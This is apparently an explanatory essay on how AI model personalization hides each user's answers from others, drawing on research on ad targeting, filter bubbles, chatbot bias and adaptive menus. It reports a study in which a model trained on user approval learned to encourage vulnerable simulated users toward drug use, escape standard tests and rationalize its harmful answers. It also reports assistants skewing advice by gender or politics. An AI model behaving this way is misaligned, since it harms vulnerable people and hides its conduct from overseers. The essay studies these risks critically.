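Answers differ most between users, often by tens of percentage points, in open-ended suggestions, the choice of sources when the assistant knows the user's favorite, and reassurance in personal conflicts. The evidence on sources is the strongest because it uses matched controls and recent models. The evidence on suggestions is weaker because the product itself may account for much of the difference.

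Numeric and yes-or-no answers usually vary less between users. Salary recommendations were the most consistent answers Weeber and colleagues measured, with correlations above 0.98 between all the cues, although older users who stated their age got figures up to $5,000 higher. Scores on knowledge tests also differ by only a few points, but the assistant may get different questions wrong for different users, so similar scores don't guarantee that two people who ask the same question will get the same answer.

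On average, the effects of the memories about jobs and the houseplant were too small to detect, as were most effects of names. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, asked three models for advice in Spanish under Chilean names that suggested a gender and a social class. Overall, the names made little difference. The main exception was advice about employment, where GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to people with high-status names and Qwen 2.5 to people with low-status ones. These two effects would have largely canceled out in an average over both models.

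## How personalization hides each person's experience from others

Users can't act on a difference between their assistants unless they know about it. The same problem arose earlier in online advertising, where companies choose which ads to show each person. In *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) argue that targeting weakens ad regulation because people no longer know what others are seeing.

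Everyone who reads a printed newspaper sees the same ads and knows that other readers see them too. Readers of the newspaper's website can't assume this, because the site usually picks ads to suit each reader's presumed interests.

A reader's personal context consists of the ads they see and facts about them, such as their interests, values and home town. Epistemic fragmentation occurs when people can't see one another's personal contexts ("epistemic" means "relating to knowledge"). It differs from a filter bubble, in which automatic selection narrows what a person sees, because someone can see a wide variety of ads and still not know what their neighbors see. Better privacy doesn't prevent it, since a company could collect less data about people and still show each of them different ads.

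### Four kinds of harm

Milano and colleagues classify the harms of advertising by whether they come from the content or its context, and by whether they come from showing something or withholding it.

| | Harm from showing something | Harm from withholding something |
|---|---|---|
| **The content matters in itself** | Bad content: a car ad built on a sexist stereotype | Omitted content: a health warning that never reaches someone |
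| **The context matters** | Exploitative context: gambling ads aimed at poor people | Deprived context: no local job ads for someone looking for work |

Some of these are much easier to notice than others. Anyone who sees the car ad can judge it, but a gambling ad may look ordinary to a person who doesn't know who else is getting it, and a job seeker can't see a missing job ad.

### Complaints from bystanders

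Advertising regulators have traditionally relied on complaints. According to Milano and colleagues, most complaints about exploitative ads come from people who are at little risk themselves but know enough to recognize the problem and worry about others. For example, a financial adviser might report an ad for a fraudulent tax scheme, or a teacher might report a fashion ad that plays on teenagers' insecurities about their bodies.

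An adviser or a teacher can object to an ad only after seeing it. If the advertiser aims it only at people in financial trouble, or only at teenagers, the viewers who would have complained never see it, and those who do are the least likely to object. Similarly, nobody can discover that employers advertise good jobs to one group and not another without seeing what both groups get.

In an article for general readers, Milano gives the example of a 2015 poster campaign on the London Underground, in which the company Protein World asked "Are you beach body ready?" next to a model in a bikini. Hundreds of thousands of commuters probably saw it, and 378 reportedly complained to the regulator. A ban and a public inquiry into socially responsible advertising followed. Fewer than one viewer in 500 complained, so oversight depended on the poster reaching those few people. If the company had shown it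 online only to people who liked the message, there might have been no complaints. Commuters could also see that other people had defaced the posters, which may have led some of them to reconsider the message.

### The limits of awareness and monitoring

One response is to tell people why they are seeing an ad and let them change their settings. Milano and colleagues doubt that this would do much, partly because platforms' explanations have been poor. But even a good explanation won't make a driver object to the car ad if he agrees with its stereotype. People also see explanations only for the ads they are shown, so job seekers can't use them to find out which ads they are missing. And if people have to be constantly on guard, they lose much of the convenience that targeting was supposed to bring.

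Regulators and platforms can also look for harmful ads themselves. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, for instance, has used simulated children to find out what ads a child would see. But whoever does the monitoring decides what counts as harmful and whom to protect, while public opinion on both keeps changing. Complaints like those about Protein World help a regulator keep up. Finding missing ads is even harder, because it would require a record of a platform's ads, or a representative sample, sorted by audience, which raises privacy concerns. Monitoring on this scale is also expensive, even with automated tools, because people have to label the examples used to train them.

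Milano and colleagues call this combination of user awareness and central monitoring the monitoring model. The monitor can see everyone's personal context, but each user deals only with the monitor. In the civic model, which they prefer, users can also see parts of one another's personal contexts and some of how the monitor works. An independent regulator would still set the rules, answer complaints and enforce decisions. Some loss of privacy seems unavoidable, because a personal context includes facts about a person.

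They suggest four ways to move toward the civic model, and think that none would be enough alone:

- Regulators could make targeting less precise, by allowing only broad categories or by requiring advertisers to include some people outside the intended group. The teacher would then see some of the ads meant for teenagers. Milano and colleagues concede that this does more for privacy than for fragmentation, unless people also learn in what context others see the ad.
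- Quotas could limit the share of targeted ads each person sees, or how often an advertiser may target a given ad. Advertisers would have fewer chances to exploit people's weaknesses, though the remaining targeted ads would presumably stay as hard for others to see as before.
- A ban on targeting would go furthest. But if advertisers matched ads to the surrounding page instead, and the platform personalized the page, people would still see different ads.
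- Technology could help to rebuild a shared public space. The Citizen Browser project planned to pay a panel of internet users to let researchers see what platforms showed them, and Facebook moved to shut it down, citing privacy. Platforms could also publish statistics on who gets which ads.

### When people lack the words

Even people who know that something is wrong may be unable to say what it is. In *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, Milano and Prunkl describe Carmita Wood, who was sexually harassed before there was a term for it. Wood came to understand what had happened after talking to Lin Farley of Cornell University, who had discussed unwanted sexual advances with students in a seminar. Farley and the students eventually coined the term. The example comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who uses "hermeneutical injustice" to mean that a gap in society's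 shared concepts unfairly prevents people from making sense of their own experience.

Milano and Prunkl argue that epistemic fragmentation can produce such injustice at several stages. People may never form the concept, because nobody notices what their separate experiences have in common. This seems especially likely when software sorts people into groups that have no everyday name. Or the people affected may have a concept that never reaches those who make the rules, as when a platform's moderators use rigid categories that users have no part in writing. People may also know a concept and not realize that it applies to them. A woman may know that some hiring software marks women down and still blame her CV when she doesn't get an interview.

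Milano and Prunkl cite two examples of discovery. A US health care algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill White patients, and Google showed fewer ads for high-paying jobs when a profile's gender was set to female. Scientists, rather than the people affected, found both patterns by comparing many cases. This supports the claim that isolated people miss such patterns, but it also suggests that experts with good data can sometimes find them without the public's help. Milano and Prunkl also grant that fragmentation can be welcome, since anonymity lets people explore ideas without fear of the consequences.

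### Targeted ads inside an assistant

Some assistants now carry ads, so part of the argument applies to them directly. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on ChatGPT by October 2026, and ads were available in 89 countries. If ad personalization is on, past chats and memory can influence which ads a user sees, although OpenAI did not initially offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

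Users can find out why they are seeing a particular ad, which is the awareness approach again. OpenAI also set central rules. In the trial described in *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, it showed no ads to users it believed to be under 18, and none near topics such as health or politics. These rules should keep ads out of some contexts where they could exploit users. But OpenAI chose the categories, and a teacher still can't easily check what ads a particular student is getting.

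Outside monitoring is coming in Europe. Milano and colleagues welcomed the draft of the EU's Digital Services Act because it called for public, searchable archives of ads. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the act's strictest rules. ChatGPT's search function will face risk assessments, independent audits, and duties to share data and publish reports (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The obligations also include ad transparency (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*), and OpenAI has until the end of December to comply.

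An ad archive is practical because an advertiser shows the same ad to many people. An assistant writes a new answer each time, so there is no obvious equivalent of the ad to archive.

### From ads to answers

The argument applies somewhat differently to an assistant's own answers, because people's chats were private long before assistants had memory. Teachers never saw students' chats the way commuters saw the Protein World poster. But to check what an assistant told students, a teacher could type in a student's question and get roughly the answer a student would get. With memory on, the assistant tailors its answer to the teacher, who loses this substitute for seeing the students' chats.

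Hagar concludes from his experiment on news sources that AI agents now resemble personalized social media more than traditional search engines, whose limited personalization makes it easier to compare what different users see. He adds that users often don't know how much these systems store about them.

Claude Opus 5.5 cited a false or unsupported article more often for a user who distrusted mainstream media, which is the closest parallel to bad content. Such users are presumably among the least likely to object, like drivers who agree with the stereotype in the car ad. This parallel is limited because no other model showed a clear increase and some of the citations were critical.

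Personalization can make omissions hard to detect. In a hypothetical case, a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the assistant leaves out an important warning because the user once complained about long warnings. A pharmacist would notice the omission in that answer, but if the pharmacist asked the same question, the assistant might include the warning because it remembers the pharmacist's job. The person best placed to notice the fault would then be unable to reproduce it. There is little direct evidence of such omissions.

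A model can learn to use context about users to exploit them, though experiments have shown this only with simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to earn approval, much as a developer might train on users' thumbs-up ratings. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use, and just 2% of them were gullible users who rewarded it for encouraging them. The model learned to encourage these users while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

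Users who compared their experiences would probably miss this as well. In a random group of ten users, the chance that none belongs to the vulnerable 2% is $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%. If one does, the other nine can truthfully report that the chatbot gave them sensible advice. The experiment doesn't show that commercial assistants behave this way. Most of the simulated users came with a description of their character, although the model also learned to target gullible users when the description didn't call them gullible.

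The evidence is strongest for deprived context. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) compared the advice language models gave to otherwise identical male and female job candidates across different ages and occupations. In 6,000 open-ended requests, 80% of the mentions of childcare support came in advice to women, and 89% of the mentions of client engagement came in advice to men. In another 80,000 requests, where only first names and pronouns signaled gender, all four models recommended higher salaries for men, with gaps ranging from \$1,594 (Llama 3.3 70B) to \$15,915 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). The models also ranked 25 terms of employment by priority, and the priority of 24 terms differed significantly between men and women.

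This advice may look fine to the person who gets it. A woman may well want flexible hours, and she can't tell from the answer that the model would have ranked stock options higher for a man. Born and colleagues point out that an employer can compare what it offers men and women, but a candidate can't see the advice given to an otherwise identical candidate of the other gender. They argue that applying a group's average preference to someone who has expressed none is discrimination, even if the models correctly predict what men and women want on average.

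It is uncertain how large such gaps are in general. Weeber and colleagues found no significant difference between the salaries that models recommended to women and men with any of their six cues, and the largest gap was \$835. The two studies may conflict because they used different models and questions. Both also used short cues and prepared prompts, so neither shows what happens in real accounts with months of memories.

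User profiles can also make advice worse for some people. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), adding a profile to memory significantly changed the scores of 11 of 15 models on a test of emotional understanding, nearly always for the worse. When the models gave emotional advice, Claude 3.7 did significantly worse for female and non-binary users than for male users, while the small model Qwen 3 4B Thinking did better for female and non-binary users. These models are now old, but the result suggests that some users could get worse advice than others even when no sentence in it looks odd.

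### Why screenshots don't settle it

Screenshots work well for sharing answers that are strange in themselves, like the ones in which ChatGPT started swearing, but they don't show the memory behind an answer. ChatGPT's shared links also leave out the memory sources and, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, the user's standing instructions. There is good reason to omit both, since they can contain private information, but without them readers of the shared chat can't tell whether ChatGPT might answer them the same way.

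People who receive a shared ChatGPT conversation can't easily investigate why ChatGPT answered as it did. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that anyone who continues a shared conversation gets a separate copy in their own account. If they ask why ChatGPT gave a certain answer, the reply presumably draws on their own memories and instructions, not on those that shaped the original.

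A bigger problem is that people rarely post what seems normal to them. The woman whose assistant recommends flexible hours has no reason to share that advice, and neither does the man whose assistant recommends stock options. Screenshots could still expose the pattern if somebody collected the ordinary ones too. Milano recalls that before Britain's 2019 election, some broadcasters asked their audiences to send in targeted political ads from their social media feeds, and that campaigners and academics used such material to find ads that might be harmful or untrue. A similar project for assistants would also need people to ask the same questions, because different questions would produce different answers even without personalization.

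### Users can talk back

The comparison with advertising is weakest where users can take the initiative. Because they start the conversation, they usually have some idea of what a good answer should do and can ask for whatever is missing. When Willison asked ChatGPT to remove the unwanted sign from his dog picture, it did. Users can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them, while people who see an ad have no comparable way to question it.

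This helps only users who suspect something, and the assistant's account of itself may be wrong. ChatGPT couldn't tell Willison how to opt out of the new memory feature. When Williams and colleagues asked their manipulative models to justify harmful answers, the models reliably rationalized them as harmless. Milano and Prunkl describe a similar danger in hiring, where an applicant given a plausible reason for a rejection may stop looking for the real one.

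A user can also pretend to be somebody else, which is harder to do with ads. A woman preparing for a salary negotiation could open an unpersonalized chat, ask for advice under her own name, and then ask again in a new chat under a man's name. One try with each name would prove little, because answers vary by chance. In the larger experiment by Born and colleagues, the salary gap was between 0.14 and 0.56 standard deviations, depending on the model. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, the number of answers she needs for each name is about

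$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

That comes to 50 answers per name for the largest gap and 800 for the smallest. Fewer might be enough, since the experiment covered several occupations and answers about a single job may vary less. Ten people could collect the 50 answers if each asked five times under each name, as long as they all used the same model and kept the assistant's memories of them out of the test.

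## What the research on filter bubbles found

People worried about personalization on search engines and social media long before assistants had memory, and the debate mixed two claims. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser warned that personalization narrows what each person sees. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) retells his example from the Egyptian revolution, when some people who searched for "Tahrir Square" got news of the protests and others got links to travel agencies. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had already worried about narrowing in *Republic.com* (2001), where he also argued that the citizens of a diverse society need some experiences in common. Without them, he wrote, they will find it harder to deal with shared problems.

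As with targeted ads, people can each get varied information without getting the same information. Suppose a town is debating a dam, and ten articles have been written in favor and ten against. One resident's assistant draws on five of each, and a neighbor's assistant draws on the other ten. Both residents get balanced information, but they have no article in common. If one of the first resident's articles misstates the flood risk and the neighbor is a hydrologist, the person best able to correct the mistake never sees it. Information can also be shared without being varied, as in a town where everyone reads the same narrow newspaper.

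Only Sunstein's claim about common experience bears directly on oversight. Most of the research tested Pariser's.

### Web search

Hannák and colleagues published the first version of their audit in 2013. They paid 200 Google users to run the same 80 searches from their own accounts. Whenever a participant searched, two nearly empty accounts made the same search at the same moment. Even these two control accounts sometimes got different results, for instance because Google was testing a change on one of them. The researchers therefore measured personalization at each position on the page as

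$$P(\text{user's result} \neq \text{control's result}) - P(\text{one control's result} \neq \text{the other's})$$

Personalization accounted for an average difference of 11.7 percentage points in Google's results, and 15.8 points in a similar test with 100 users of Microsoft's Bing. The top results varied least. Most of the personalization on Google came from location, so searches for chains such as Gap and Home Depot brought up different local stores. Factual searches like "what is gout" hardly varied. But some political searches were among the most personalized, including "human rights" on Google and "tax cuts" on Bing.

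A user's past behavior mattered much less than the researchers expected. They created accounts that each favored one well-known news site. Every day for a month, each account ran 24 news searches and clicked on its site whenever the site appeared among the top ten results. By the end, the favored sites ranked about where they did for an account that never clicked on anything. (One search could affect the next, but only for about ten minutes. Someone who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters would see stores in Hawaii.)

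These searches date from 2012 and 2013, and an assistant's memory can have a far larger effect. In Hagar's experiment, one remembered sentence about a favorite publisher produced personalization that a month of clicking on Google had not.

Later audits focused on politics. *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages* (Robertson, Lazer and Wilson, 2018) studied 187 people who installed a browser extension in the weeks after Donald Trump's 2017 inauguration. The extension ran political searches simultaneously in an ordinary window and an incognito window, which withheld the person's cookies. The two pages of results differed little, though the difference was 19% greater for people logged in to Google. *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (Robertson, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) also used data from 187 participants and found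 "little evidence" for the filter bubble.

Comparing two browser windows on one computer shows how much Google adapts its results to the user's cookies, but not how much results differ between people. Both windows presumably reveal the same location, and location was the main source of differences in the earlier audit.

Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, recorded what people saw when they searched for whatever they liked. Several hundred Americans took part around the elections of 2018 and 2020. The researchers gave each news site a score from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. They then subtracted the average score for strong Democrats from the average for strong Republicans:

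| Partisan gap in | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News that Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News they clicked on in Google's results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news they visited online | 0.206 | 0.134 |

On this scale, the 2020 gap in what Google showed people is only slightly larger than the difference between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, while the gap in what they visited is about the difference between Fox News and Breitbart. The gap in search results came partly from Republicans and Democrats typing different searches. Strong Republicans also visited more unreliable news than strong Democrats did, but Google didn't show them more of it.

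Tech Policy Press' *Strong Republicans asymmetrically select into echo chambers when searching Google, researchers conclude* notes that the samples were tiny compared with Google's user base. The result is also weak evidence about common experience because it relies on average scores. If one person sees two sites that score −0.3 and 0.3, and another sees two sites that both score 0, their averages are identical even though they have seen none of the same news.

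Other evidence suggests that search results overlapped considerably. For *Searching for Elected Officials*, Wan, Guo and colleagues (2025) searched Google for members of the US House of Representatives every day in late 2020, from all 435 congressional districts and Washington, DC. Seven sites, including Twitter and Wikipedia, supplied 64.2% of the 302 million results, although two people can visit the same site and read different pages.

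### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Facebook had more scope for personalization than a search engine, because it chose each user's feed from everything that their friends, groups and followed pages had posted. Around the 2020 US election, its owner Meta worked with outside academics to test the effects of changing users' feeds.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes an experiment that replaced some users' personalized feeds on Facebook and Instagram with feeds that showed the newest posts first. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the change did not let in more opposing views, as it should have if the algorithm had been keeping them out. On Facebook, the share of posts from politically like-minded sources fell only from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from opposing sources also fell,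 from 20.7% to 18.7%, while the share from sources in between rose. Most of the like-minded material must therefore have come from the friends, groups and pages that users had chosen. After three months, users with the new feed were not significantly less polarized than those who kept the old one.

In a second experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept Facebook's algorithm but had it rank like-minded sources lower for half of 23,377 volunteers. Over three months, this cut the like-minded share of what those users saw from 53.7% to 36.2% and raised the share from opposing sources from 20.7% to 27.9%. They also became more likely to click on, like or comment on the like-minded posts they still saw. The altered feed had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, including dislike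 of the other party and belief in false claims. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 0.12 standard deviations on any of them.

Nyhan and colleagues offer several explanations. Politics made up about 7% of what a typical user saw on Facebook, and people also got information from many other places. People are also hard to persuade, especially during a bitter election. Extreme cases were less common than the phrase "echo chamber" suggests, with about one in five of all American users getting more than 75% of their posts from like-minded sources.

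Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not undo years of earlier Facebook use. They also acknowledge that, for ethical reasons, it only reduced like-minded content. Adding more might have polarized people, even though removing some did not make them more moderate.

Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers", as Iyer reports. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) identified a flaw in the comparison with the newest-first feed. During that experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ordinary algorithm to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, so the control group was using a version of Facebook with stricter controls on misinformation than usual.

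This matters most for the finding that the ordinary feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed. Using separate data, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views dropped by about 24% around the time of the emergency changes, so the changes may account for much of the difference. They acknowledge that the two periods don't line up perfectly, and add that the public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes were made or what effect they had. It seems that even a well-funded team with unusual access can misjudge a system if the normal version changes during the study.

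These experiments measured narrowing and its effect on opinions, but another part of the project came closer to testing Sunstein's claim. It tracked links to political news among 208 million American users to see whether conservatives and liberals saw the same ones. Many links reached mainly one side, according to UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023). Iyer explains that the two audiences overlapped less in what the feed showed them than in what it could have shown them, and less still in what they clicked on. Both the algorithm and the users' choices therefore reduced the news that people had in common.

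### Chatbots that take a side

Chatbots could narrow what people learn in a different way, because the user steers the conversation. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 Americans to research a disputed question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, and then write a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine, and others used a chatbot built on GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. All the systems drew on the same 47 documents per topic, split almost evenly between the two sides, and the researchers instructed the chatbot to stay neutral.

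The researchers labeled each query by whether it leaned toward the participant's existing opinion, leaned against it or did neither. For each participant they calculated

$$\frac{\text{queries that favor the opinion} - \text{queries that oppose it}}{\text{all queries}}$$

On average, 1% of a person's queries were one-sided with the search engine, 15% with the plain chatbot and 16% with the chatbot that gave links. People made between three and four queries each, so 15% is roughly half an extra one-sided query per person. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people write to a chatbot in fuller and more opinionated sentences, much as they would talk to another person.

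The one-sided questions had mixed effects. Chatbot users' opinions shifted no more than searchers' did, and their essays were no more one-sided. But when everyone then read two new articles, one for each side, chatbot users favored the article that matched their views by a wider margin. On a five-point agreement scale, the gap between the two articles was about 1.8 points for chatbot users and 0.8 for searchers.

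The comparison may exaggerate how much more selective chatbot users are. People using the search engine could be selective later, when choosing which articles to open, and they opened more articles that agreed with their views than articles that opposed them (4.5 on average, against 3.3). The search engine also matched words by sound, a crude method that may have encouraged people to type bare keywords.

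In a second experiment, the researchers gave 148 new participants a chatbot secretly biased toward or against each participant's opinion, and compared them with the earlier users of the neutral chatbot.

| | Chatbot agrees | Neutral | Chatbot disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One-sided queries** (net share) | 43% | 16% | 12% |
| **One-sided sentences in the essay** (net share) | 52% | 35% | 16% |
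| **Shift toward the user's original side** (six-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

A chatbot that agreed with people clearly affected the questions they asked. Its effects on their essays and opinions were in the same direction, but the differences from the neutral chatbot narrowly missed statistical significance. A chatbot that disagreed did little to make people's questions more balanced.

The most important result for oversight is that participants, on average, noticed a chatbot's bias when it opposed their views but not when it agreed with them. In a routine check, the researchers asked whether the chatbot seemed biased, on a scale where 3 meant neutral and higher numbers meant biased toward the participant's own view. Participants gave the opposing chatbot an average of 2.64. They gave the agreeing chatbot 3.28, which was not significantly different from the 3.05 for the neutral one.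 If an assistant leaned toward every user's own politics, nearly everybody might therefore honestly describe it as fair.

The researchers in this study set each chatbot's bias from a survey answer, so the chatbots did not have to learn anyone's opinions. In 2025 and 2026, Jain and colleagues and Hagar showed that some models do adapt to a user's politics, but neither measured whether the answers changed anyone's opinions. There is evidence that assistants sometimes lean toward the user's views, and older evidence that this affects what people ask next, but no experiment here follows the same people through the whole process over months.

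Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou, writing in The Scholarly Kitchen in 2026, expect the process to reinforce itself. They argue that a social platform shows people more of what they clicked on before, while an assistant can produce new ideas in the user's own language and from the user's own assumptions. Searching the web doesn't necessarily help, because the assistant may word the search as the user would and miss research that uses unfamiliar terms. Their argument rests on plausible mechanisms, and it is still unclear how strong the effect is in practice.

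### From a list of links to one answer

Some of the reassuring results will probably carry over to assistants. Personalization does not make persuasion easier, and people still get information elsewhere. In a September 2025 survey that Hagar cites, only 4% of respondents had completely replaced Google searches with questions to a chatbot. A chatbot can also present both sides of a dispute in one answer, including arguments that readers would miss if they clicked only on links they agreed with. People using the neutral chatbot asked more one-sided questions than people using search, but their essays were just as balanced. Pariser's critics can also fairly point out that the last panic about personalization rested on striking anecdotes that looked much less typical once researchers had measurements.

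But the search audits were reassuring mainly because they found that Google personalized results very little, so they don't show that heavy personalization is harmless. Assistants use more information about each person, and their developers advertise this.

The form of the answer also affects what users can see. When a search engine moves a page from second place to sixth, users can still see it and open it. When an assistant reads ten articles and builds its answer from three, the user may see links to those three but usually has no sign of the other seven. The studies of Google could separate what the algorithm offered from what people chose, and they found that people's choices accounted for most of the narrowing. An assistant that composes an answer makes much of that choice before the user sees anything.

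A ranked list also leaves the documents themselves alone. Two people may find an article at different positions, or only one of them may find it, but it says the same thing to both. They can send each other the link and argue about a particular paragraph. An assistant can change the paragraph. Its links preserve some common ground, because two users who follow the same citation will reach the same page, though only if they bother to follow it. In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, adding links made no difference to how one-sided people's questions were. (Google's AI Overviews now place composed answers among ordinary search results, so people who never open a chatbot may face the same problem.)

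The experiments on polarization are the least relevant to oversight, even if their results hold for assistants too. If personalization never changed anyone's vote, an assistant could still give some users a wrong dosage and others the right one, and measuring political attitudes would not reveal the error. Catching it depends on the overlap between what people see, which most of these studies did not measure. The one that did, on Facebook's political news, found much less overlap than readers would expect from the word "reassuring".

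A reader of Staiman and Zhou's article took a more hopeful view in the comments, arguing that bias can be useful to society as long as it is personal. If everyone's assistant leans a different way, a group may consider more possibilities than if one assistant misled them all in the same direction. But the group benefits only if its members compare their conclusions and can work out why they differ. Scientists on one team can do that because they argue over the same data, which two strangers with separate assistants don't have.

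## Why predictable software is easier to learn, explain and repair

Software adapted to its users decades before AI assistants existed, mostly by rearranging menus. Menus are much simpler than conversations, so researchers could change one thing at a time and measure the effect on users.

### Menus that rearrange themselves

Mitchell and Shneiderman (1989), in *Dynamic versus static menus*, had 63 people do 24 tasks with a menu-controlled program. The menu items stayed in a fixed order for 12 of the tasks. For the other 12, the program kept moving the most frequently chosen items to the top. People who began with the moving menus were significantly slower at first than people who began with fixed ones, even though the reordering should have saved time. By the second set of tasks, the type of menu made no difference to speed, so the moving menus slowed people down only while they were still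 learning the program. Even so, 81% preferred the fixed menus.

Adaptation has worked better in other cases. Course slides from the University of British Columbia describe a telephone directory that moved frequently used names nearer the top of its menus. In a test with 26 users, it was 35% faster than a fixed directory and led to 60% fewer errors. In *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues (2006) suggest that the changes didn't disrupt users' habits because the directory had over a thousand entries, too many for people to learn where each one was.

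Findlater and McGrenere (2004), in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, tested whether it matters if the software or the user changes a menu. Twenty-seven students picked items from menus with a special four-item section at the top. In one version, those four items never changed. In another, the software chose two items the student used often and two the student had used recently. In the third, the students chose the items themselves. The sequence of selections came from an office assistant's real use of Microsoft Word, but the researchers replaced the commands with cities, drinks and occupations so that knowing Word wouldn't help.

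Each student made the same 200 selections twice with each version. The second time, students took an average of 307 seconds with the fixed menus and 332 with the self-adjusting ones. The 22 students who had properly set up their own menus took 301 seconds with them, almost exactly as long as they took with the fixed ones. Fifteen students preferred the menus they had set up, eight preferred the self-adjusting menus and four preferred the fixed ones.

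The fixed menus had an unfair advantage, though, because the researchers had filled the top section with the items they knew the students would need most. A designer can't know that in advance. The self-adjusting menu was slower than these ideal fixed menus but faster than an ordinary one. Students took 354 seconds with it in the first round, against 411 with the customizable menu, which worked like an ordinary menu until they set it up.

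Keeping familiar commands in place also matters. In one version of Word that Gajos and colleagues built in 2006, useful commands moved from their usual menus to the main toolbar. Another version copied useful commands to a separate toolbar and left everything else in place. Moving commands should have saved more clicks, but in a speed test with eight experienced users, only copying was significantly faster than the unchanged program. In a separate test with 26 people doing realistic tasks, such as editing a poster, only copying was rated significantly higher than the unchanged program.

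How often the software changes may also matter. Sears and Shneiderman's *Split Menus* reports two usability studies in which putting frequently used items at the top cut the time people needed by 17 to 58%. Their menus changed at most once a session, while Findlater and McGrenere's could change after every click.

*Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes how often an adaptation is right from how predictable it is, meaning how easily users can model its strategy in their heads. In the experiment, 23 people found and clicked a series of buttons in Word, where an extra toolbar offered eight buttons they might need. The predictable version of the toolbar always held the eight most recently used buttons, while the other version changed at random. The researchers designed the tasks so that each version held the right button 50%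 of the time in one set and 70% in another.

| | Random | Predictable | 50% accurate | 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time for a set of tasks** | 186 s | 188 s | 197 s | 177 s |
| **Felt in control** (out of 7) | 3.7 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| **Knew when the toolbar would help** (out of 7) | 2.3 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

People worked faster with a more accurate toolbar, but not with a more predictable one. They also found a random toolbar that was right 70% of the time more useful and less frustrating than a predictable one that was right 50% of the time. A system that nobody understands can therefore be the better choice if only one person's convenience matters.

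Most participants could correctly explain how the predictable toolbar chose its buttons. They often described the random toolbar as random, but assumed it was trying to "guess" or "help". This difference matters for oversight because someone who knows that the predictable toolbar shows the last eight buttons used can tell it is broken if the button they just used is missing, whereas no arrangement of buttons on the random toolbar would be evidence of a fault.

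### The short menus of Office 2000

Microsoft tried adaptive menus on the general public. Office 97 had 4,500 commands, and journalists were calling it "bloatware". Office 2000 therefore showed a short version of each menu first, and users could wait a few seconds or click an arrow to see the rest. Office added a command to the short menu when someone picked it from the full one, and removed commands that went unused for a while. Users could turn the feature off or reset it, but they couldn't see or edit what it had recorded about them.

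In Microsoft's *Combating the Perception of Bloat (Why the UI, Part 3)*, Jensen Harris explains why Office's personalized menus failed. No initial short menu suited everyone, because people use very different features. Anyone who couldn't find a command had to read the menu twice, because the hidden commands appeared among the visible ones. The software also often chose the wrong commands to show, so a command could be in its place one day and gone two days later. Most customers, especially companies, turned the feature off. Microsoft's *The End of Personalized Menus* (2006) announced that it would be off by default in the next version of Office.

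Harris was promoting a new design at the time, so he had a reason to criticize the old one. Gajos and colleagues wrote in 2006 that nobody had published a formal study of the Office menus, and that users reacted strongly both for and against them. Steven Sinofsky, who led Office, recalls in Hardcore Software's *052. Alleviating Bloatware, First Attempt* that some corporate customers also worried about support calls in which the helper couldn't be sure which commands the caller saw. A laboratory test of one person at a time could not have revealed this problem. A reader's comment under Microsoft's announcement gives an example in which the helper says the command is seventh in the menu, but the caller's menu has only six.

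### How colleagues pass on their settings

The call goes wrong because the helper is describing a place on their own screen. Naming the command would help if the caller's menu were only in a different order. If the command were hidden, the helper would have to find out what the caller sees before giving any advice.

But people can customize software heavily and still help one another. Mackay (1990) studied 51 staff members of Project Athena, a large computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in *Patterns of Sharing Customizable Software*. They could edit files that controlled almost everything about their programs, from colors to keyboard shortcuts. More than three-quarters had received such files from colleagues when they joined. To learn about customization, most groups preferred asking a person to reading a manual, though systems programmers did not. Anyone could design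 their own screen layout, but 78% used the same basic one, so two staff members picked at random had about a 60% chance of both using it.
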